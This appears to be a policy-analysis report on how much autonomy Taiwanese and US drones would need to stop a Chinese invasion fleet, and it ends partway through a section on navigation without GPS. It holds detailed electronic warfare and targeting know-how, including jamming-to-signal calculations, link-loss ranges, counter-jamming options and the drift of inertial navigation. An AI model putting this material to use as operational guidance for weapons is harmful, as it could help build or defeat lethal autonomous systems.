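# How much autonomy Taiwanese and US drones would need in a war over the Taiwan Strait

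## The invasion scenario and the meaning of drone autonomy

Taiwan is a self-governing island of some 23 million people that the People's Republic of China claims as its territory. The Chinese Communist Party would prefer to unify with the island peacefully, but it has never ruled out force. The Taiwan Strait, about 170 km of open water, separates the two. Planners in Taipei and Washington have come to see drones (uncrewed aircraft, boats and submersibles) as a cheap way to stop an invasion fleet in the strait, largely because Ukraine has used them to hold off a bigger army and sink Russian warships in the Black Sea. Most of Ukraine's drones, however, have a remote pilot, who sends commands and receives video over an operator link by radio, satellite or cable. A Chinese invasion would very likely open with an attack on such links, so the drones' value to Taiwan's defense would depend heavily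 on their autonomy, meaning how much they could do without a link.

### The course of an invasion

*Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026) is a detailed public account of how drones might be used in such a war, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The word "hellscape" comes from Admiral Samuel Paparo, who announced in June 2024, as commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, that he meant to fill the strait with uncrewed weapons if China invaded. In the wargames the report draws on, the war has three phases: Chinese strikes on the island, the crossing and landing, and a breakout from the beaches towards Taipei.

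The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, would begin by trying to blind Taiwan's satellites, cut its digital networks and jam GPS and similar navigation systems with radio noise so that receivers cannot use their signals. Soon afterwards, it would launch thousands of air and missile strikes against aircraft, ships, missile launchers, radars and headquarters. *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, describes much the same opening. Rosenbach, Lee and Russell (2025) count roughly a thousand mobile short-range ballistic missiles across the strait, eight minutes' flight from the island. Pettyjohn and Campbell think that Taiwan could do little to stop this bombardment and should not exhaust itself trying. They think its small mobile units should instead hide, survive and wait for the invasion ships.

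The fleet would cross only then. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that the Chinese navy can land 19,000 troops in a single trip. By comparison, the Allies landed 156,115 on the first day in Normandy. The ships would therefore have to make many trips, and any ship that Taiwan puts out of action in the first wave would be missing from every later one. The large amphibious ships would stop some distance offshore, under the cover of the fleet's air defences, and release landing craft and helicopters for the last stretch. Landing craft carry guns and shoulder-fired missiles but lack the radar and firepower of the warships they leave behind. The targets would therefore be less well defended near the shore, which would help the defenders only if they still had weapons left to fire.

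China might of course choose a blockade instead, which the Belfer Center authors consider more likely. The CNAS concept covers invasion only.

### Four zones of defence

Pettyjohn and Campbell divide the approach to Taiwan into four zones. Their scheme includes one-way attack drones, which fly to a target, often a distant one, and explode on it. It also includes FPV (first-person view) drones, which are small and cheap. A pilot steers an FPV drone using video from its camera, usually flying it into the target.

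| Zone | Distance from Taiwan | Uncrewed weapons | Range called for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer layer | 80 to 40 km | Long-range one-way attack drones | at least 300 km |
| | | Drone boats | 750 km |
| | | Underwater drones | 100 km |
| Middle layer | 40 to 5 km | Medium-range one-way attack drones | 50 to 100 km |
| | | Multirotor drones that lay mines | 80 km |
| | | Loitering anti-aircraft missiles | 150 km |
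| Final run | last 5 km | FPV drones and small quadcopter bombers | about 5 km (FPV) |
| Beach | shoreline | FPV drones, drone bombers, armed ground robots | about 5 km (FPV) |

In the outer layer, nobody on the shore can see the ships. Pettyjohn and Campbell assume that Taiwan would know roughly where the fleet was and which way it was heading, but would lack the live tracks and long-distance communications needed to send a particular drone at a particular destroyer. They therefore propose that operators give up most of the choice of targets and send the weapons to a kill box, an area in which the weapons may attack what they find. There, the weapons would engage any ship that their own sensors detected. *Hellscape Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026), an article that condenses the report, acknowledges that the aim is chaos rather than precision. Decoys and a smaller number of cruise missiles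 would arrive with the drones, so that Chinese crews would have to use their limited interceptors against everything.

The paper estimates that a raid of 100 one-way attack drones and 50 Harpoon anti-ship missiles could damage about ten ships, and that the drones alone would hit only two or three. The Chinese navy has more than 140 major surface warships. This rough estimate rests on pessimistic assumptions about the drones' reliability, but it suggests that cheap drones at this distance would be useful mainly for making Chinese ships use up their defensive ammunition before the missiles arrive.

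The middle layer is a minefield with drones over it. Multirotor and small underwater drones would lay mines and replace them wherever the PLA had cleared a lane, while attack drones struck landing craft moving through the minefield. Loitering missiles, which circle over an area and use optical sensors to look for aircraft, would keep Chinese helicopters and slower aircraft away from the minelayers. Part of this is still only a proposal, because Taiwan's current Wanxiang mines weigh between 600 and 1,000 kg, too much for most drones to carry. Pettyjohn and Campbell want a new mine of about a tenth of that weight.

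At 5 km the defenders can see their targets. The beaches are small, so landing craft would have to come in waves of about 20, and each wave would take about ten minutes to reach the shore. FPV drones would attack them alongside short-range missiles and laser-guided rockets. The PLA's long-range jammers would be too far away to interfere, though the landing force might carry small ones that break a drone's link just before it hits. On the beach, mines at the exits would hold the troops in place while bombers and FPV drones attacked them. Pilots would control some of the FPV drones by wire, which radio jammers cannot affect.

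Drones therefore need less autonomy as the fleet approaches. In the outer layer, Pettyjohn and Campbell want drones to have both autonomous navigation, which means reaching the area without satellite navigation or an operator, and autonomous terminal guidance, which means steering themselves during the last stretch before impact. For the final 5 km, they want only terminal guidance, as a safeguard against jamming.

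### Why Taiwan can use cheaper drones than the United States

The invasion fleet has to come to Taiwan, so an FPV team hiding near a landing beach can wait for it. US forces based elsewhere would have to send their drones much farther. Okinawa, which has the nearest large US bases, is some 600 km from Taiwan, and Guam is roughly 2,700 km away. Drones that cover such distances need bigger airframes, better engines and more fuel, so the same budget buys fewer of them. Pettyjohn and Campbell therefore argue that hellscape makes more sense as a Taiwanese plan than as the American one Paparo described.

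Drones also need more autonomy the farther they fly. A drone launched from the beach flies for a minute or two within its pilot's sight, but one launched from a distant island may spend hours over the sea, beyond the horizon of any ground radio and possibly without GPS.

The United States could avoid this problem by storing drones on Taiwan before a war. CNAS (2024) recommended that Washington consider this for short- and medium-range types, while also buying "good enough" long-range drones and one-way attack drones with fairly simple autonomy to use against ships. But the stockpile would have to survive the opening bombardment, and unless US troops were on the island, the Taiwanese would have to launch the drones, making them effectively Taiwanese even if the United States owned them. An American long-range anti-ship missile costs about $3 million and takes two years to produce, according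 to the Belfer Center report, so a long-range drone could cost many times as much as an FPV drone and still be much cheaper than the missile.

### What a drone can do by itself

People use "autonomous" loosely, which causes confusion. A United Nations panel found that the Kargu 2, a Turkish drone, had independently engaged fighters in Libya in 2020. The Belfer Center's *What are Autonomous Weapon Systems?* (February 2025) repeats the finding but says the drone is not fully autonomous because people still have to select its targets. Settling such a dispute requires knowing which task the drone performed alone.

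Drone autonomy can cover four tasks. Navigation brings the drone to the right area. Target selection determines which object to attack. Terminal guidance steers the drone into that object. Coordination divides the work among many drones so that they do not all attack the same landing craft. A person can perform any of these tasks over the operator link, and a designer can automate one and leave the rest to people.

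In the last 5 km, an FPV drone may well need only one of the four autonomous functions, terminal guidance. Ukrainian companies already supply a simple and cheap target lock of this kind under the name "pixel lock". The pilot flies the drone by hand towards the landing craft and marks one of them in the video image. The drone then follows that craft, even if a jammer cuts the link. It does not navigate or select its target autonomously, and it exchanges no data with other drones.

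Selecting a target without an operator can take very simple technology, so it is not necessarily the most advanced of the functions. Pettyjohn and Campbell describe an underwater drone with a ship counter, a device long used in sea mines. The counter lets the first ships pass and detonates the drone at a later one, in the hope of hitting something more valuable. No person picks that ship, and the mechanism does little more than count. Selecting the right ship is much harder, and how much that matters depends on which other ships are in the area.

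Unlike the other functions, coordination can take place entirely off the drones. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, distinguishes autonomy on the drone itself from "orchestration", the software that merges reports from many sensors, assigns tasks and tracks whose drone is where. Ukraine has such software in a system called Delta, but it does not make individual drones independent. A single FPV strike still takes three to six people, and most drones that lose their link crash or drift off course. Orchestration from a headquarters also needs working communications, which the PLA would attack first.

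### Where US policy draws the line

The US Department of Defense defines autonomy for its own forces by only one of the four functions. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that these definitions depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. A "fire and forget" missile may use sophisticated guidance to home on its target and still be semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target.

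The directive binds only US forces, but its terms can be applied to the Taiwanese scheme. The FPV drone with a target lock is semi-autonomous. A one-way attack drone that flies to a kill box and attacks whichever ship it detects is, on the natural reading, autonomous, even if its electronics are crude. It would attack even a ship that nobody knew was in the box, and it is hard to see how an operator could have selected that ship. Still, the wording leaves some room to argue that a commander who sends the drone against the invasion fleet has selected a "target group". The directive does not cover mines or munitions that an operator guides by hand, for instance along a wire, so a wire-controlled FPV drone seems to fall outside it. An underwater drone that travels to a position and then waits like a mine is a borderline case.

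US policy allows autonomous weapons, subject to senior review, and requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 revision kept that phrase, as CNAS (2023) noted in an annotated copy.

The definitions are in dispute. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for an update rather than a rewrite. The CSIS paper argues that the term should include software that selects targets and directs other weapons, because the lethal decision is made in that software rather than in the weapons it directs. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, so newer wording may replace the 2023 version.

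### The Belfer Center's five levels

Rosenbach and colleagues measure autonomy differently, on a scale from one to five. They devised the scale after interviewing experts, and drew on earlier schemes such as the engineering society SAE's levels for self-driving cars. At level five, people decide when and how to deploy the weapon and give it no guidance after that. It must navigate, identify targets, work with other drones in a swarm, interpret the intentions of those it meets from their behaviour, and comply with the law of armed conflict. They place the Switchblade, an American one-way attack drone that needs an operator to set its target, at level two or three at most. They think the United States needs level four or five for a war over Taiwan.

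A single scale of this kind combines abilities that a drone can have separately. The drone in the kill box selects its target alone, which would make it autonomous under the directive, but it cannot understand anyone's intentions and does not need to communicate with other drones, so it falls well short of level five. This partly explains why two reports that both assume a jammed strait recommend such different weapons. Pettyjohn and Campbell want large numbers of fairly simple weapons that attack any ship approaching Taiwan. The Belfer Center report calls for weapons that can adapt to a changing battle and apply the rules of engagement on their own. In February 2025, it estimated that level five weapons with the power, range and intelligence to defend Taiwan were five or more years away, so 2030 at the earliest.

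## How jamming and distance cut the operator link

An operator link usually carries commands and video on separate radios at different frequencies. Losing either stream normally ends an FPV attack, because the pilot needs both to steer the drone to its target. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) includes footage from a Russian drone in which the message RXLOSS appears on the screen as Ukrainian jamming cuts off its commands. Some drones can return to base by themselves when they lose the command signal.

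Over the strait, jamming and the curve of the Earth could each cut an operator's link to a drone. Both effects depend on distance, so simple arithmetic gives a reasonable estimate of where the link would fail.

### The ratio of jamming to signal

A jammer has to send its noise on the receiver's own frequency, and for commands that receiver is on the drone. The noise does not block the operator's signal, but if it arrives much stronger, the receiver can no longer pick the signal out. In open space a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so that at twice the distance it has a quarter of the strength. Dividing the jamming power that reaches the drone by the operator's power gives the jamming-to-signal ratio:

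J/S = (Pj Gj / Ps Gs) × (ds / dj)²

Here Pj is the power of the jammer and Ps the power of the operator's transmitter, both in watts. Gj and Gs are the gains of their antennas, which express how strongly each antenna concentrates its power towards the drone. dj and ds are the distances from the jammer and the operator to the drone. The formula omits the frequency and the drone's own antenna because they affect both signals equally. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare*, a set of lecture slides, gives the same formula inverted, as signal divided by jamming.

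Suppose a pilot on the shore has a 1 W controller, the drone is 20 km out, and a ship 2 km beyond it carries a 10 W jammer with the same kind of antenna. The jammer transmits 10 times as much power, and being 10 times closer to the drone makes its signal another 10² = 100 times stronger there. The jamming therefore arrives 1,000 times stronger than the commands. This ratio is 30 decibels (dB), or ten times its base-10 logarithm. To match the jamming by power alone, the pilot would need a 1,000 W transmitter, which would be very easy for the PLA to locate.

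A link can survive a jamming-to-signal ratio above 1. In a U.S. Air Force Academy student problem, a radio-guided missile's receiver tolerates jamming up to about 16 times as strong as the signal, though a ratio of 1,000 would far exceed that limit.

The formula contains only the ratio of the two distances, so a short flight gives little protection when the drone is much closer to the jammer than to its pilot. An FPV drone 4.5 km from its pilot and 500 m from a landing craft with the same 10 W jammer faces a jamming-to-signal ratio of 810, almost as high as that of the drone 20 km out.

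Signals weaken faster close to the surface. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (Warrington, 2022) uses a rule for low antennas in which received power falls with the fourth power of distance. In one example, two radios are 3 km apart and a jammer is 4 km from one of them. The jamming at that radio is about twice as strong as the signal, and the radios would have to move to within 2.5 km of each other for the signal to match it. That distance falls to 1.9 km if the jammer moves 1 km closer and rises to 3.1 km if it moves 1 km away, in which case the signal is stronger than the jamming at the original 3 km. By the same rule, the drone 20 km out would face jamming 100,000 times stronger than its commands, so the free-space figure probably understates the jammer's advantage over a drone flying just above the water.

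### Why video is harder to protect

The video link is also vulnerable to jamming, even though the pilot receives it on shore, far from the ship. In the worked case, the ship's jammer is 22 km from the pilot's antenna and the drone is 20 km away. If the drone transmits video at 1 W, the jamming is about eight times stronger than the video signal when it reaches the pilot. Pointing a directional antenna at the drone would not help much, because the ship lies in the same direction.

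But video needs far more capacity than commands do. Stick movements amount to a few thousand bits per second at most, and a moving picture takes millions. Claude Shannon's theorem of 1948 gives the highest rate at which data can pass through a noisy channel:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B the channel width in hertz, and S/N the signal-to-noise ratio. With jamming 1,000 times stronger than the signal, a 1 MHz channel could in theory still carry about 1,400 bits per second. At that rate, a very good radio might get a few commands through, but no usable picture. A command radio can also repeat an order a fraction of a second later, and the delay will hardly affect the drone.

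Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* reports that in Ukraine, cheap control radios that hop between frequencies cope fairly well with Russian noise jamming, while video remains an "acute vulnerability" for both sides.

### The horizon

The radio frequencies that drones use travel in nearly straight lines, so the bulge of the Earth eventually blocks them. The atmosphere bends the waves slightly downwards, which extends their reach a little. ATIS's *radio horizon range (RHR)*, an entry in a telecommunications glossary, allows for this bending by treating the Earth as a third larger than it is. In metric units, its formula comes to

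distance in km ≈ 4.1 × (√h1 + √h2)

where h1 and h2 are the heights of the two antennas in metres. For a drone at 50 m and an antenna at 10 m, this gives 4.1 × (7.1 + 3.2), or about 42 km. Beyond that distance the pilot loses the drone even if nobody is jamming, and more transmitter power will not bring it back.

| Antenna on Taiwan | Antenna on the drone | Link ends at about |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1 m (drone boat) | 17 km |
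| 10 m | 5 m (drone just above the waves) | 22 km |
| 10 m | 50 m | 42 km |
| 10 m | 300 m | 84 km |
| 500 m (hilltop) | 50 m | 121 km |

In the zones that Pettyjohn and Campbell propose, the horizon hardly matters in the last 5 km. A drone at 50 m would just barely stay in contact across the middle layer, which ends 40 km out, but one flying low to avoid radar would lose contact about halfway across. In the outer layer, a drone would have to climb higher to stay in contact with an ordinary mast. Drone boats are worst off because they are meant to fight in the outer layer, but the horizon would cut them off from a 10 m mast less than 20 km out.

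Flying higher keeps a drone in contact with its pilot at longer range, but it also gives the fleet's gunners more warning. Radar has much the same horizon as radio, so a ship's radar 20 m above the water could detect a drone flying at 50 m from about 47 km away and one flying at 300 m from about 90 km. A hilltop antenna would extend the link without the drone having to climb, but the PLA could find and bomb it, and Taiwan's central mountains would block the signal to anything launched from the east coast.

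### Drone losses to jamming in Ukraine

Most public figures on drones lost to jamming come from the units that do the jamming. In *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025), the Ukrainian 7th Air Assault Corps reports that it suppresses "up to 95%" of enemy drones. The corps published this to mark a day honouring electronic warfare troops and did not explain how it calculated the figure. The figure might describe only its best sector or best week, so it is of little use for planning.

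Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days* reports that jammers operated by Ukraine's 413th "Raid" Regiment suppressed 646 FPV drones and 50 larger Molniya drones, or about 37 a day. This count also comes from the unit itself, and a loss rate can't be calculated from it without knowing how many drones got through.

Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, draws on six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas, in one of the most active sectors of the front. Jalopnik's *Why Cheap FPV Drones Aren't The Future Of Airpower* gives the overall success rate from that account as 20 to 30% of missions. Jamming can explain only some of the failures, because others came from broken parts, bad weather and trees that blocked the signal. The figure comes from a single team, but it is a better guide than the jammers' claims because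 it measures successes as a share of all missions.

Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones "lost" due to EW increased to 45%* gives an older estimate that Ukraine was bringing down 45% of Russian drones by electronic means. The estimate covers Shahed-type drones, which generally fly to a programmed position by satellite navigation, so it is weak evidence of how jamming affects operator links.

Any rate would soon be out of date. Bailey and Kagan (2024), in *A Defense of Taiwan with Ukrainian Characteristics*, a study for the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) in Washington, found that neither Russia nor Ukraine had gained a lasting lead in jamming or in drone communications. A new measure could spread along the whole front in two to three weeks, and a software change could take only days. According to the Belfer Center report, drones in Ukraine had become less effective since late summer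 2024, partly because of jamming. Schwennesen nevertheless concludes that interference with control links has not broken Ukraine's small-drone forces.

Taiwan would have less time to adapt. Its pilots would face many Chinese jammers for the first time during the landing, and a few days of failure on the beaches could matter more than a recovery three weeks later. Bailey and Kagan also note that ships are excellent jamming platforms and could disrupt communications at long distances. Taiwan's own jammers could also bring down its drones. In 2024, neither Russia nor Ukraine had found a way to prevent this in close fighting.

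Hanacek and Richards are more optimistic in *The Arsenal of Autonomy* (August 2026). They accept that jamming counters drones well but think creative design and tactics can mitigate it. Whether they are right depends on how far over water each remedy works.

### Frequency hopping

The cheapest remedy is to use frequencies that the enemy is not jamming. In 2023, drones in Ukraine used a few standard frequencies. The radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov told Ukrainska Pravda that by August 2025, about 20% of the drones in one frontline area flew on 400 to 490 MHz, about 30% on 720 to 1,020 MHz, and the rest on other frequencies.

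A hopping radio changes frequency many times a second in a sequence that only the sender and receiver know. The American SINCGARS military radio, for example, hops 111 times a second between 30 and 88 MHz. A jammer that does not know the sequence has to spread its power across the whole band, but only the power inside the receiver's channel interferes with the signal, as the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electromagnetic Attack* explains. If the ship in the worked case has to spread its 10 W over 100 channels, each channel gets 0.1 W, and the ratio falls from 1,000 to 10. Some control radios would work at that ratio. Hopping helps video much less, because the picture already fills a wide channel and leaves little room to hop.

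With hopping of this kind, a small jammer's signal would be as strong at the drone as the pilot's commands once the drone had covered about three-quarters of the distance from the pilot to the ship. For a landing craft 5 km away, the jamming would be stronger than the commands over the last 1.2 km, which an FPV drone at 100 km/h crosses in a little over 40 seconds. For a ship 30 km away, it would be stronger over the last 7 km, which takes more than four minutes. A warship could easily power a 1,000 W jammer, whose signal would match the commands after the first quarter of the flight.

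Hopping also weakens long-range jamming, which Pettyjohn and Campbell assume would not reach the final 5 km. The U.S. Air Force Academy slides describe an aircraft with a 2,000 W jammer and an antenna gain of 20. If the aircraft were 100 km from a drone and the pilot were 3 km from it, the jamming signal at the drone would be 36 times stronger than the signal from a 1 W controller with a plain antenna. If the jammer had to spread its power over 100 channels, its signal would be weaker than the controller's. So the assumption seems sound for drones with hopping radios but doubtful for the simplest ones. If the drone were instead 20 km from its pilot, the jamming signal would be 1,600 times stronger than the controller's without hopping and 16 times stronger with it.

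Two developments reduce the benefit. Warrington describes reactive jammers, which listen across part of the spectrum and transmit as soon as they detect a signal. A fast enough jammer can follow the hops and put its full power into the channel in use. Jammers have also become small enough to fly. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* reports that Russia has fitted some Shaheds with jammers against the interceptor drones that Ukrainian operators steer into them. The interceptor has to fly very close to the Shahed, and therefore to the jammer. Early results look mixed, but Taiwan would also want interceptors of this kind.

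### Relay drones

A relay drone hovers between the pilot and the attack drone and passes signals between them, which greatly extends the range that the horizon allows. A relay at 500 m over Taiwan's coast could reach a drone up to 121 km away, beyond the outer layer, if that drone were flying at 50 m.

A relay does less against jamming if it stays over the coast. When an attack drone is 2 km from a 10 W jammer and 60 km from a 1 W relay, the jamming it receives is 9,000 times as strong as the relay's signal. If the relay follows to within 10 km of the drone, the ratio drops to 250, and hopping over 100 channels would reduce it to 2.5. But the relay would then be within reach of the fleet's air-defence missiles and of Chinese fighters, which Pettyjohn and Campbell expect to fly at least 100 sorties every two hours. Shooting down one relay could cut off every drone that depends on it.

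ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes Russian work on forms of relay, including mesh networks, in which drones pass messages to one another, and motherships, which carry smaller drones towards the target. A mesh can survive the loss of some drones, though every relayed message uses more of a crowded radio band. Taiwan could plausibly use relays to keep contact across much of the middle layer, at least until the fleet noticed them. In the outer layer, they would probably not last long enough to guide more than the first attacks.

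### Satellite links

A satellite link lets an operator reach a drone beyond the horizon. It is also harder for a ship to jam, because the drone's antenna points at the sky and picks up little from the sea surface. Jamming from an aircraft above the drone would work better, and a powerful transmitter aimed at the satellite could drown out the drone's video there.

The company that owns the satellites may be a bigger worry. On 1 February 2026, SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet service. The Institute for the Study of War found that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at longer ranges. This is good evidence that satellite links make long-range control possible in a heavily jammed war, and that a private company can end that control within a day.

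Taiwan has had trouble getting satellite internet service. Talks with SpaceX broke down in 2022 over a Taiwanese rule that required majority local ownership. In 2023 Chunghwa Telecom, the island's largest telecoms company, signed up with OneWeb, a rival to SpaceX's Starlink, to provide a backup for telephones and government offices if Taiwan's undersea cables failed. To use the service for weapons as well, Taiwan would need the satellite company's permission and terminals light enough for a drone and cheap enough to lose on a one-way flight. Drone boats would be more likely to use it because they can carry more weight.

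Pettyjohn and Campbell expect PLA jamming to make satellite communications unavailable off the beaches. That may be too pessimistic for a modern network with thousands of satellites, but Taiwan would find out only once the war had begun. It could reasonably build drones that do not need satellite links and use the links where they work.

### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. Commands and video travel through the glass, so neither jamming nor the horizon blocks them. The Belfer Center report notes that Ukrainian forces went back to guiding drones by wire because of jamming. Russia also uses fibre-optic FPV drones. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) lists them among the weapons Russian forces use against Ukrainian jammers, radars and drone pilots.

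The Kyiv Independent reported in 2026 that the price of a 50 km spool of cable had risen from about $300 to about $2,500. An ordinary radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350, so one spool can cost as much as seven drones. Both armies import most of their cable from China, often from the same suppliers. Taiwan could hardly import cable from China during an invasion, so it would have to stockpile it or find it elsewhere.

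A 50 km cable could span the middle layer, but the drone has to lift the whole spool, which leaves less weight for explosives. Over the strait, the cable would also settle on moving water, a problem Ukrainian pilots mostly do not have. Waves and currents could drag on it throughout the flight, and any boat that crossed it might snap it. A flight of a few kilometres would probably end before this mattered much, but one of 30 km would be risky. Pettyjohn and Campbell limit wire control to short-range FPV drones, which seems about right.

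Cable does not protect the pilot either. Watling describes how Russian forces hunt drone pilots to push them back from the front and so shorten their drones' reach. This could be decisive on a Taiwanese beach, because an FPV drone with a 5 km range cannot reach the water if its pilot has had to retreat 5 km inland.

### Where Taiwan would have to assume link loss

Planners should assume that there is no operator link beyond 40 km. At that range, the horizon blocks direct radio links to boats and low-flying drones even without jamming. Restoring the link requires either a relay that survives near the fleet or a satellite service that Taiwan does not control. Weapons for the outer layer may still receive an occasional message, but they must be designed to work without one.

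Between 5 and 40 km, the link would often work at the start of a flight and fail before the end. How early it failed would depend mostly on the jammer. With frequency-hopping radios, a small jammer on a landing craft might block the link for the last quarter of the distance, and a strong one on a warship might block it for the last three-quarters. A pilot can use a target lock only if the ship shows up clearly in the video before the link fails, and at 20 or 30 km it may well not. A drone for this zone therefore has to cope with losing its link to the pilot several kilometres short of any ship.

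The Belfer Center report assumes that communications would be impossible, which looks too strong for distances under 5 km. A pilot using a frequency-hopping radio could probably steer the drone most of the way, but would likely lose the link over roughly the last kilometre, or sooner if the landing craft jammed the video. A pilot using a cable could steer until impact.

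## Navigating over open water without satellites

A one-way attack drone bound for the outer layer has to find its own way to the fleet once it loses contact with its operator. A satellite navigation receiver costing a few dollars can give its position to within a few metres anywhere over the strait, but Pettyjohn and Campbell expect the PLA to jam GPS, so they want these drones to navigate without it. How hard that is depends mostly on how far a drone can stray from its course and still find a ship.

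### Why satellite signals are easy to jam and spoof

A GPS receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. The satellites orbit at about 20,200 km, so their signals are extremely weak by the time they reach a drone. A GPS satellite sends the equivalent of about 500 W towards the Earth. If a ship 20 km from the drone carries a 10 W jammer with a plain antenna, the jamming-to-signal formula gives (10/500) × (20,200/20)², so the jamming is about 20,000 times stronger than the signal. A civilian receiver can tolerate jamming perhaps 1,000 times stronger than the signal, because it knows the signal's code and can pick it out of the noise. At that tolerance the jammer would be effective out to 90 km. A drone flying at 50 m would still be below the ship's horizon at that distance, so it would lose GPS more or less as soon as it came into the ship's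 view.

Spoofing means sending false satellite signals that make the receiver compute a wrong position. The format of the civilian signals is public, so anyone with the right equipment can imitate them. Aviation Week's *LITEF Develops Resilient Receiver Against GPS Jamming, Spoofing* describes jamming as the less challenging threat. One reason is that a jammed receiver stops giving a position, and the drone can then switch to another method, while a spoofed receiver keeps giving positions that look normal.

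Both methods work in practice. The Belfer Center report attributes the drones' declining effectiveness in Ukraine to GPS spoofing as well as jamming. Ukrinform's estimate that 45% of Russia's Shaheds were lost to electronic warfare is better evidence about satellite navigation than about operator links, because Shaheds are guided by satellite.

### Anti-jam antennas and military signals

In an anti-jam antenna, a processor combines the signals from several small antennas so that anything arriving from the jammer's direction cancels out. The satellites are in other parts of the sky, so most of their signals still get through. A good anti-jam antenna can weaken the jammer's signal a thousandfold. The 10 W jammer would then block GPS only within about 3 km, but a 1,000 W jammer would still block it within about 28 km.

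Each extra element lets the antenna cancel roughly one more jammer. Russia has been fitting larger antennas to its Shaheds. Intelligence officials and experts cited in *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* (Livingstone, 2026) estimate that Ukraine now needs about twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded drone. An invasion fleet could carry dozens of jammers. From far away they would all lie in much the same direction, which helps the antenna, but a drone near the fleet would have them on several sides.

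The United States also has an encrypted military signal, M-code, which resists jamming better and is much harder to imitate. According to *GPS Modernization* (2024), by the congressional auditor GAO, the first satellite able to broadcast M-code was launched in 2005, but delays to ground systems and receivers have kept most forces from using it. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Spent Decades and Billions Hardening GPS* (2026) reports that the Pentagon cancelled the $6.27 billion replacement for the GPS control system in 2026. The Pentagon's test office warned that full M-code was still not in operational use, according to the Spanish news site Vozpopuli. Taiwan would also need American keys and receivers, and Washington may hesitate to put them in thousands of cheap drones that the PLA could recover from the sea.

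Taiwan could sensibly fit anti-jam antennas to its better drones so that they could use satellite navigation for more of the flight. It could not count on satellite navigation working near the fleet.

### Dead reckoning

The oldest substitute is dead reckoning. The drone starts from a known position and estimates its current position from its heading, speed and time since launch. This method needs only a compass, an airspeed sensor and a clock, and it works at night, in cloud and over water. But nothing corrects its errors, so they grow throughout the flight.

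A drone flying 80 km from the coast to the far edge of the outer layer at 50 m/s takes 1,600 seconds, or just under 27 minutes. If its heading is wrong by 1 degree, it ends up 80 km × tan 1°, or about 1.4 km, to one side. A speed error of 1% puts it 0.8 km short or long.

Wind matters more because an airspeed sensor measures the drone's speed through the air, not over the water. Over 1,600 seconds, an unmeasured wind of 5 m/s carries the drone 8 km off its computed position. In winter, the northeast monsoon often blows through the strait at twice that speed. A forecast accurate to within 2 m/s would reduce the error to 3.2 km at most. But Taiwan's weather service would have to produce that forecast during a bombardment, and the wind 80 km out to sea may differ from the wind at the coast.

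### Why inertial sensors drift

An inertial navigation system measures the drone's movement directly. Accelerometers sense changes in speed and gyroscopes sense turns. A computer adds up the accelerations to get speed, then adds up the speeds to get distance. It sends and receives nothing, so no jammer can affect it. But every small sensor error goes through both additions. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount b, the position error after time t is

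error = ½ × b × t²

If the bias b is a ten-thousandth of the acceleration of gravity, or about 0.001 m/s², the error after 1,600 seconds is about 1.3 km. A cheap sensor with ten times that bias would be 13 km out. Gyroscope errors can be worse, because if the system misjudges which way is down by 0.1 degrees, it counts part of gravity as forward acceleration and the error reaches 22 km. On a flight this long, the formula overstates all these errors by about 40%, because it leaves out an effect of the Earth's curvature that slows the drift.

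The motion sensors in phones and cheap drones are tiny silicon structures whose readings shift with temperature and vibration. Better systems use laser or fibre-optic gyroscopes, which cost more because makers machine the parts precisely, calibrate each unit over a range of temperatures and sell far fewer of them. A phone-type sensor costs a few dollars, while an aircraft-grade system can cost tens of thousands, possibly more than the rest of a cheap drone. This is why *GNSS-Denied Semi Direct Visual Navigation for Autonomous UAVs* (2022) calls small, light drones extremely dependent on satellite navigation.

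Expensive inertial systems also drift. *Belief-Driven Quantum Magnetometer Control for GPS-Denied Navigation* (2026) uses data from survey flights near Ottawa, in which the aircraft's navigation-grade system was between 92 m and 2.2 km off when the test periods began. *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS* (Muradoğlu, Johnsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 trial by the Australian company Q-CTRL. A top-grade inertial system aided only by an airspeed sensor finished a 365 km flight 19.3 km from its true position. On the same route, with a full measurement of the aircraft's velocity, it was only 319 m off. Wind probably accounts for much of the difference, since an airspeed sensor cannot detect it. At the same rate, an 80 km flight aided only by airspeed would end about 4 km off.

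A drone could navigate more accurately if something outside it occasionally corrected its position or measured its speed over the surface. Several methods do this well over land, but most of them fail over the open sea.

### Matching camera images to maps

A drone can find its position by comparing what its camera sees with stored satellite images. Over land, this typically works to within tens of metres or better. *NGPS* (2026) describes such a system for drones flying at 60 to 150 m. It has to run on a small onboard computer and allow for the camera's tilt, differences in scale and changes on the ground since the satellite took its picture.

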